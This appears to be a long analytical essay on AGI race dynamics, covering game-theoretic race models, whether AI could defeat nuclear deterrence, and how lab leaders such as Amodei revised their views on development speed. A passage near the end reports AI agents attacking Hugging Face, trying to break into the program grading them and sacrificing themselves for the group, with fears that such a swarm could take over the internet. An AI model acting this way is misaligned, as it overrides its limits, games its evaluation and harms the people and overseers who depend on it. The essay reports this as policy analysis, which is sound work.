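Suppose the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0. AGI is worth 100, costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The leader can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower can expect −200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. If each player would lose 10,000 instead, they could expect −1,930 and −2,000, and leading would still be better by the same 70. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them.

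In what Tan calls the "suicide region," players rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. In this example, they rush if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but they expect to gain only if it is worth more than about 263. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000, the second threshold would rise to about 2,500 and the first would not change. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race, because it would only make people expect a larger *D*.

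The model comes closest to "better us than them" when each player believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra advantage, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

*D* × (*π* for oneself − *π* for the rival).

If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, the premium is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. Leading is now better by 170, and the player would deploy AGI even if it were worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying first. If the loss from catastrophe were 10,000, the premium would be 1,000, so the developers who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

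Such a player isn't necessarily making a mistake. If its AGI really is safer and its rival really is about to deploy, going first reduces the risk for everyone. But both players can believe their own AGI is safer, although at most one of them is right, and both then lose time they could have spent on safety research.

Tan assumes that whoever builds AGI first will gain complete military, political and economic dominance over the other side. Whether a lead in AI could achieve this against a nuclear-armed state is disputed, but the result would hold with less than complete dominance. In the example, the rush would stop only if the follower could expect at least 44% of AGI's value. Companies might come close to that share if they kept catching up with each new leading model as quickly as they have so far.

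The result depends more heavily on the assumption that if one player waits, the other is certain to deploy. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way. But if the rival might also wait, and both players get 0 when neither deploys, then deploying first in the original example is better only if the chance that the rival deploys is above 65%. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000, that chance would have to be above 96.5%. So the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal after all, and a larger one favours waiting unless the rival is almost certain to deploy.

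### Would anyone want to race alone?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual case for an AGI race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. If both states hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for each state whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each instead of 3. This reasoning works only if racing alone is better for a state than both holding back.

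Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing would be very dangerous. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers. First, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Second, only extremely fast progress could produce such an advantage, leaving little time to learn how to control a system that could defeat the world's armies. Third, even if its makers did control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

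A state could avoid a war in a few ways, but none of them supports the case for racing. If the rival doesn't realise what superintelligence could do, it isn't racing, so the state has no one to race against. If the state plans to work in secret, it has to hide enormous data centres. And if the rival doesn't attack because it expects to win, the race must be close, so the leader has no time to spare for safety.

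Katzke and Futerman therefore give different payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races, which is called a trust dilemma. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back if *p* is more than about 11%. This low threshold is why they think an agreement could survive imperfect inspections. But they chose the numbers for illustration, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would have to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

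They also show how a rational state could build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, with results it considers equally bad. The United States will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. China can make the same calculation about the United States. But the 20% depends partly on what the United States does, and an agreement that brought that chance below 10% would reverse the decision.

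The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works only against people who accept its assumptions. It doesn't apply to a company that is racing for customers or cures. It also requires both governments to take the dangers seriously. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggested that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. A government that believed this would work would see less danger in racing alone, and might face a prisoner's dilemma while its rival faced a trust dilemma.

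In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that the choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Above that, each will pause even if the other races.

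Someone who thinks a catastrophe would mean extinction could easily put it above the higher threshold, while someone who imagines a severe but temporary disaster might not reach the lower one. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but the model does not always favour a pause. Under some conditions the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it, so a careful developer can't count on others to follow its example. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two competitors.

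### What law, verification and agreements change

The simplest versions of these models leave out laws, inspections and binding agreements, which could change developers' incentives. In the first example from *Racing to the Precipice*, both teams cut their safety levels to 0.5. If a law made both stay at 0.9 or above, the risk of disaster could be no higher than 10%, and neither team would lose its place in the race by obeying. They would still be tempted to cheat, especially in a close race, and the law would bind only developers in its jurisdiction. A law is a practical solution for companies in one country, but a race between states would require a treaty.

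Tan proposes that developers pay a large deposit before deploying AGI and lose it if the AGI proves unsafe. Only the leader would risk losing a deposit, so that risk would not cancel out as the damage from the catastrophe does. In the example where the catastrophe does 1,000 in damage, a deposit of 350 would be enough to remove the advantage of going first. To make developers as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice *D*, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that if *D* were the damage from global ruin. But even a smaller deposit would make rushing less attractive.

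Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could check them without learning many other military secrets. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so inspections may work only for a while. Armstrong and colleagues' result about information also still partly applies. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint if the weaker side learns that its rival has nearly finished. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each side was keeping to a limit, not how capable its systems were.

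An agreement that required several developers to approve a launch would weaken the unilateralist's curse, but only if they judged the system's safety independently. They would need different tests and evaluators, because five labs using the same flawed test could all approve the same unsafe system.

Trust between the United States and China may be harder to establish than inspections. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing look for a coordinated plot against China and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs. When she explained Amodei's case for democracies leading in AI to a Chinese man who works closely with AI researchers, he could hardly believe there was nothing more to it. People who suspect a hidden motive are likely to hear a call for restraint as an attempt to hold China back.

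American developers may be misreading China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because there is nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also warn that China may feel forced to race if that story becomes widely accepted. American developers who speed up because they think China is racing could therefore push China into racing.

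The saviour premium would survive most agreements, because each developer could still believe it was the safest. Independent evaluators with equal access to every lab could reduce the premium, but they would not satisfy Liu. He objects to Anthropic because he expects it to keep the best AI for a few people, even if it builds that AI safely. To change his mind, American labs would have to credibly promise to share what they build.

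## How far the case for speed depends on AI overcoming nuclear deterrence

Tan's model, like many arguments for racing, assumes that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else. But American lab leaders usually have China in mind as the rival, and China has nuclear weapons. Whichever country came second could still destroy the other's cities, unless the disarming premise is true and the winner's lead in AI let it prevent a nuclear strike.

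Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early full statement of the premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main comparison was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20 to 30 year lead in military technology beat an Iraqi army of about the same size in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

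Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War can't show how much a technological lead would help against a country that does. Aschenbrenner therefore added that the advantage would probably be enough "even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". He argued that better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would enter the rival's territory undetected and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival fired.

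Much of his case for speed rests on this claim. Because of it, he thinks the loser of the race could lose its freedom and the winner could enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. For the same reason, he expects any treaty to fail, since a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. If deterrence survives, the loser keeps its independence, the winner can't force China to accept its rules, and a country gains much less by breaking a treaty.

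### Submarines and missile trucks

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. The political scientist James Fearon had already argued this more firmly in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

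Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier while engineers make submarines quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

Winter-Levy thinks AI could help most in finding submarines by combining faint clues. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, a moving submarine may leave a slight wake that satellites can see, and navies also have sonar and intercepted messages. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine the AI found. But the attacker would need an enormous number of drones, most of which can't stay out for long, and some would have to operate where the other side could sabotage them. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay fairly close to home, where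 their own navies can protect them. A defender can also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy doesn't think the US Navy ever came close to being able to destroy them all at once, but the episode shows that a nuclear power can be slow to notice a weakness.

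Missile trucks look like an easier problem for AI. The United States probably has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades, so there is plenty of material for training a system to recognise them. An attacker could destroy a launcher without knowing its exact position by bombarding the area where it might be with nuclear warheads. If AI greatly narrowed that area, the attacker would need far fewer warheads.

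However, the defender has cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, build decoys or make the trucks drive faster, and in a crisis it can shoot down satellites. Winter-Levy emphasises that many of these measures need no advanced technology, so a country could protect its weapons without matching its rival's AI.

An attacker also has to succeed against nearly every target at once. Suppose it must destroy 100 submarines and trucks, and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying them all is

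0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To be 99% sure of getting every target, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each one. Real failures would not be independent, because a single flaw in the attacker's software could leave dozens of targets intact.

Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate such an attack's chance of success, since thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right and no realistic test is possible. Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Deterrence can hold even if Geist is wrong, as long as a president who is told that an AI has found every Chinese weapon still has doubts.

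### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 parts, including radars, satellites and mobile command centres. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. AI would make little difference against these, because finding a bunker doesn't help if a direct nuclear hit can't destroy it.

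Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and the hardest to assess. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and every large system has some. But an attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the defender might take the intrusion for the start of a war. Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws. They can also keep crucial systems off the internet and, as Fearon suggests, combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper.

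Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear strike destroys the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead. Cyberattacks are therefore most dangerous when combined with other methods, because an hour's delay could give the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons.

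Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. Aschenbrenner pointed to Israel, which with its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in 2024. But if a country stopped 99% of 1,000 nuclear warheads, ten would still get through. The United States is also far larger than Israel, and missiles from Russia or China would travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

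A country that lost confidence in its missiles could still deliver its bombs in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and asks why a desperate government couldn't smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. An AI might detect every attempt, but he thinks discussion becomes pointless if people keep granting AI new powers of this sort. If AGI could do anything physics allows, including control a president's mind, there would be worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

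This is a fair complaint about some arguments, but it doesn't justify Fearon's flat prediction that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution". He shows that disarming a well-prepared rival would be extraordinarily hard, but he can't rule out an invention that nobody has thought of, and people expect superintelligence to be good at inventing things.

Defenders of deterrence also disagree about how successful an attack would have to be. Most academic specialists think destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On the policymakers' view, a lead in AI could give a country some extra power to threaten others even if it could not disarm them completely. How much would depend on what losses its leaders would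 accept.

### Progress too fast for countermeasures

Nearly all these defences take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that deterrence could fail if AI gave one side new abilities faster than the other could respond, either because AI progressed very quickly or because a government was slow. The danger would be greatest if the new ability were invisible. A rival would notice millions of sensors in the ocean but might not notice that an AI had suddenly become much better at interpreting existing satellite images.

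In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in detail that a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Pimpale argues that the high cost of countering nuclear weapons has protected them more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s, and thinks this could shift the advantage to the defender. The leading country could then afford satellites that watch the whole ocean, swarms of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

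The cost case for missile defence is weaker than it looks. Pimpale's example of interceptors becoming cheaper than missiles assumes that an interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only match the missile's price of $1 million, and decoys are cheaper than both.

A tenfold fall in costs is also hard to achieve by automating office work. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and administration made up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut spending on manufacturing, materials and launches by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale gives some reason to think this is possible. A device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000, though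 its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the forecast requires savings like this almost everywhere.

If a first strike had already destroyed most of the rival's weapons, however, interceptors would only have to stop the rest. In the example with 100 targets, if each survivor can fire one missile and the attacker has a 90% chance of stopping it, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 37% to about 90%. Several imperfect methods together can be much more dangerous than any one alone, and combining them is a better argument for the disarming premise than assuming perfect sensors or a perfect shield. The true figure would be lower than 90%, though, because a surviving submarine would fire far more than one missile.

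In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale adds that a surprise attack in peacetime would face fewer hidden targets. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, and most countries keep only some of their submarines at sea at a time. An attacker could fire from submarines near the coast and hit inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders might need more than 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response.

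A worried government could reduce this danger quickly by sending out more submarines and dispersing its trucks. This would cost money and make accidents more likely, but it would be much faster than building a fleet of interceptors. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival, and that America now leads China by about seven months. The attacker would therefore need a much longer lead than anyone has now, and would have to keep most of its preparations secret. Recursive self-improvement might produce such a lead, or help the attacker do more with a short one.

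Whether AI could overcome a country's nuclear deterrent also depends on that country's own AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China even if it won the race to AGI, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has many more warheads than China but little ability to compete in AI, so the United States might eventually erode its deterrent. Smaller nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable. If this is right, the premise that the winner could disarm its rival is least likely to be true of the United States and China, the rivalry people most often apply it to. China would find it at least as hard to disarm the United States, which has more warheads than China and a leading AI industry.

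### What a lead would be worth if deterrence held

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Economic growth from AGI would likewise not ensure that a country could coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

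Losing the race could still harm the United States. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the country would lose its ability to police the world, though it could still defend its own territory. They point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about Ukraine to risk a nuclear war. A China with far better AI might win conflicts in the South China Sea for the same reason. Fearon likewise thinks AI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, although he expects better sensors and weapons to favour defenders on the whole.

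They present the race to AGI as a dilemma. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner won't rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, the race is extremely dangerous whoever is ahead, because frightened governments will take risks to keep their ability to retaliate. Those governments might let more officers launch weapons, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a code to stop them.

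The first half of the dilemma convincingly answers the claim that the winner takes everything. The second half is a weaker argument against racing. If AGI could disarm a country, a government would still much rather have the AGI than let a rival have it, however dangerous the race. Goldstein and Salib show that such a race would be terrible, which is a strong reason to seek an agreement. But a government that thought agreement impossible could accept everything they say and still race.

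Governments will also act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on leaders' expectations than on how close anyone is to AGI. A government that wrongly believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons could attack the rival's data centres. Lalwani therefore wants officials to be careful when they talk about racing to a wonder weapon. The same advice would apply to the heads of AI companies, whose forecasts governments take seriously.

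### What Amodei and OpenAI have said

In January 2026, Amodei accepted that the threat of nuclear retaliation might still protect countries from conquest, but he was "not totally sure" that it would work against millions of AI geniuses. He thought AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Perhaps none of this was feasible, he wrote, but "it seems too high stakes to take a risk".

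Aschenbrenner thought a lead in AI would probably disarm a rival. Amodei's more cautious argument requires only a real possibility that it would, so most of the evidence that deterrence will probably survive doesn't refute it.

He also described ways to conquer a country without disarming it. AI surveillance and propaganda might let a foreign power take over so gradually that there is never a clear moment to respond with nuclear weapons. Or an attacker might send a huge swarm of drones and bet that its victim would not start a nuclear war to stop them. In a footnote, he suggested that such a swarm might seem worse than a conventional attack but not as bad as a nuclear one, making it hard to know how to respond.

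These routes are harder to dismiss than the mouse-sized drones because an attacker wouldn't have to find any submarines. But governments have faced both problems before. During the Cold War, NATO worried that the Soviet Union would take small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war, and that it might doubt American promises to defend Europe. NATO responded by making the threat more believable, partly by stationing American troops where an invader would have to fight them. Fearon would add that an invader can't be sure how a desperate government will react, and that a few nuclear weapons are enough to make invading a terrible bet. Gradual conquest by propaganda is more troubling, but Winter-Levy describes the record of using information campaigns, cyberattacks and sanctions to coerce nuclear powers as "extremely mixed", and he calls even that description generous. Fearon expects AI propaganda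 to make people more divided and distrustful rather than unite them behind a foreign ruler.

Amodei and the defenders of deterrence disagree most clearly about countermeasures. He argues that a country could defend itself against powerful AI only with comparably powerful AI. This is plausible for contests between drone swarms or between hackers, which he was mainly discussing, but much less plausible for hiding nuclear weapons, which relies heavily on netting, decoys and deep water. In another footnote, Amodei recommends that democracies make their nuclear forces more secure, but he warns against assuming that this would be enough, since nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do.

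Amodei would fear a Chinese lead even if no country could conquer another. He imagines a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers can't defeat one another but each uses AI to control its own people permanently. Nuclear weapons would not prevent this, and might make it worse by protecting the dictators from outside interference. But an American lead would not prevent it either, unless the United States could force China to change. If China built the same tools two years later, its people would escape that control for only two more years. This fear is a better argument for denying China advanced chips, which he also wants, than for building AGI sooner in the United States.

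OpenAI has been less definite. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four of its employees, draws on interviews with former officials and other experts and concludes that nobody can yet say how AI will affect deterrence. It lists Aschenbrenner's essays and the RAND volume that contains Fearon's chapter among several widely cited works, without saying which is right. The interviewees included Michael Horowitz, one of the volume's editors.

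The main example concerns submarines. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The example is a useful warning about how slowly navies buy ships, but it assumes faster progress only in finding submarines. If AI also made research on quiet engines and decoys ten times as fast, submarines might be no easier to find, and a navy could add decoys to existing submarines without waiting for new ones.

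Pruet and colleagues also explain why the speed of progress matters. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, it has much more reason to attack before that happens. They don't say which case is more likely, so on this point their paper gives no firm support to Altman's argument that democracies should get to AGI first, though it doesn't contradict him.

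In 2025, before he joined Meta, Alexandr Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. According to Pruet and colleagues, the paper argues that the prospect of one state's dominance is so threatening that it calls for a new security regime. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes the idea of a decisive lead very seriously, but uses it to argue that rivals should deter one another from seeking that lead.

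### Putting numbers on "too high stakes"

Amodei's reply has the right form, because people should sometimes act on small risks of enormous harm. But racing has enormous risks too, so a decision depends on how the two compare. Suppose that racing cuts a rival's chance of reaching AGI first by 30 percentage points, say from 50% to 20%, and that domination by the rival would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe caused by AI. If the rival would use any chance to disarm its opponents, racing is worth it as long as the risk of catastrophe it adds is smaller than

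cut in the rival's chance of winning × chance that the disarming premise is true.

Someone who thinks the premise has a 20% chance of being true should accept up to

0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percentage points

of extra risk. If analysis like Fearon's persuades them to lower that chance to 2%, they should accept only

0.30 × 0.02 = 0.6 points.

The stakes are equally high in both cases, but racing justifies only a tenth as much risk in one as in the other. If racing added 3 percentage points of risk, it would be worthwhile only to someone who thought the premise was at least 10% likely to be true. Appealing to "too high stakes" can't settle whether to race without some estimate of this kind.

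Amodei also describes other routes to conquest, which make this effect smaller. Suppose there is an independent 5% chance that a winner could dominate its rivals without disarming them. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.2 points to about 2.1 as confidence in the disarming premise drops from 20% to 2%. The fall is still large, but most of the remaining case for racing would then rest on drones, surveillance and propaganda. People who want to change Amodei's mind would have to answer those arguments as well as the one about submarines.

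Other assumptions lower the figure. A rival that could disarm its enemies might choose not to. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. If there were a 50% chance that a winner would use its power, every threshold would halve. Each would halve again for someone who thought domination only half as bad as extinction, perhaps because people can sometimes overthrow a dictatorship.

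Thirty points is also a high estimate, especially for one company. Several American labs are at the frontier, so if one of them hurried, China's chance of winning might fall by only one point. That would justify 0.2 points of added risk if the premise had a 20% chance of being true, and 0.02 points if it had a 2% chance. One company's haste would probably add less risk than a whole country's, but its leader can't credit their own decision with the entire benefit of an American victory.

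A government could also get some of the benefit without racing. Export controls might lower China's chance of winning without making American labs less careful. Better protection for submarines and command networks would lower the chance that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. If it cut that chance from 20% to 10%, the acceptable risk from racing would fall from 6 percentage points to 3.

### Which reasons depend on the premise

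Most of the reasons lab leaders give for speed have little to do with nuclear weapons. If AI could not find nuclear-armed submarines and deterrence held, a cure for cancer would be just as valuable, and delaying it would do as much harm. Anthropic's worry that a less careful lab will lose control of its AI would also remain, because deterrence works by threatening governments that want to survive, and an AI that had escaped its makers might have no cities to threaten.

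OpenAI's founders feared instead that one person or company would use AGI to create a dictatorship. Nuclear weapons offer partial protection, because a company that controlled AGI would struggle to rule the world while several governments had nuclear weapons. But a company or president might use AI to seize power at home, and no government can use nuclear weapons against a coup in its own capital.

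The case for a lead that gives time for safety work depends partly on whether AI can overcome nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want democracies to get far enough ahead that they can slow down at the most dangerous moment. A country needs that lead to pause safely if coming second would mean conquest, but if deterrence would still protect it, it could pause with a smaller lead or none and lose mainly money and influence.

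| Reason for speed | Does it need the disarming premise? | What remains if deterrence survives |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies must reach AGI first or face conquest | Yes, unless one of Amodei's other routes to conquest works | The risk of gradual takeover or a called bluff |
| A democratic winner could impose safety rules on everyone | Yes, against nuclear-armed states | Persuasion, trade and pressure on weaker states |
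| A lead would give democracies time to make AI safe | Weakened without it | Some extra time, but less need to be ahead before slowing down |
| The United States must keep its power abroad | Weakened without it | Possible losses over Taiwan and the South China Sea, but not of American territory |
| One company or person might use AGI to become a dictator | Weakened without it | The danger of a seizure of power within one country |
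| A careful lab should lead so that a careless one doesn't lose control of AI | No | The whole argument, with its other weaknesses |
| AGI will cure disease and end scarcity | No | The whole argument, including the cost of delay |
| People should merge with AI, create digital successors or settle space | No | The whole argument, though it gives little reason to hurry |
| The company's mission is to build AGI or make it go well | No | The mission, which doesn't require being first |
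| AGI is near | No | The forecast, which doesn't by itself justify speed |

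## What has changed lab leaders' minds about speed

If nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, anyone who wants to race because the winner could disarm its rivals should now be less keen to race. But an outsider can't easily tell whether that has happened, because a lab leader whose view stays the same after reading Fearon might be ignoring the evidence, or might never have based that view on the prospect of disarming rivals.

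A belief responds to evidence if different evidence would have made the person hold it more or less firmly. Suppose two executives both want to build AGI quickly and both find Fearon convincing. One wants AGI because it might cure cancer. She can fairly carry on as before, because her conclusion never depended on AI being able to find submarines. The other has always said that the winner could disarm its rivals. Now he says that drones will give the winner control instead, and when someone rebuts that argument, he keeps his conclusion and switches to propaganda as the reason for it.

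People sometimes have several good reasons, so a new one is not always an excuse. It helps to check whether the executive mentioned drones before his earlier argument failed. He should also be at least a little less confident after losing a reason that mattered to him. If he is as sure as before, the disarming premise was probably never why he wanted to race.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei is the best case to study because he published his reasoning both before and after he changed his position. In January 2026 he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and allowed only for a slight slowdown if export controls first put democracies further ahead. In September he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. At the end of November he outlined legislation that included speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

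Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building AI. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face and other targets by OpenAI's agents, who also tried to break into the program that was grading them. By his account, agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

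In January, Amodei had written that there was a decent chance much stronger action would eventually be justified, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The July attack was concrete, and a danger 6 to 12 months away is imminent. He had said in advance what kind of evidence would change his mind and then changed it when that evidence arrived, which people who only want to defend a position rarely do.

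The acceleration is a less convincing explanation for his change of mind, because he had predicted it. In January he already thought AI might build its own successor within one or two years, and he did not recommend slowing down then. Seeing the forecast come true may have made him more certain, but it taught him less than a surprise would have.

He also explained why he did not want to slow down in 2023, when others called for a pause. He thinks nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so looking for dangerous behaviour in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. This is a good argument about alignment research, but he now thinks extra time would also be useful for public debate about how society should use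 AI, and people could have used an extra year for that in 2023 too.

### What he still believes about China

Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, but he doesn't think democracies should slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian regimes. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies did. Pimpale put that lead at about seven months, so getting the full year or two would require the United States to lengthen its lead or China to slow down as well.

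Amodei hopes for both. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he recommended selling China no AI chips or chip-making equipment, improving security at the labs, and cracking down on unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). His January plan was also to build a lead and use it to proceed carefully, so he has partly changed his mind about how much of the lead to use and how soon.

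In November, Amodei still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits will be great, and companies can build it safely. But on 6 December he wrote that if there were a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it". According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), he thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long. He still opposed a pause by the United States alone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

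His answer on 6 December shows more about his reasons than either essay does. A global pause would delay a cure for cancer just as long as an American one, and it would not make AI any harder to build safely. It would remove only one of his three objections, the danger of an authoritarian lead. If he would accept a pause once that danger was gone, his case against pausing rests mainly on China.

Research on deterrence should therefore matter a great deal to Amodei, but there is no sign that it has changed his view. Neither of the causes he gave in September concerns nuclear weapons. Fearon's chapter had been out since 2025 and Winter-Levy's interview since March, but he changed his position only after the July attack. When he explained why a Chinese lead would be dangerous, he wrote that China could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". He could accept everything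 Fearon says about submarines without changing that sentence. He had already written about drone swarms in January, so he did not invent the drone argument to replace one that had failed. Many democracies have no nuclear weapons, and a Chinese drone force could threaten Japan or Taiwan even if America's deterrent were perfectly safe.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes Amodei's sentence about drones and argues that he asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and engineers to produce drones, military units that know how to use them, and a lead that lasts long enough to matter. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI would obey the Chinese government while warning that it may escape human control. That is not quite fair, because Amodei mentions the risk of Chinese projects losing control before he mentions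 drones. But Amodei does need to explain how a lead of some months in AI would become control over other countries, and his example in brackets doesn't explain it.

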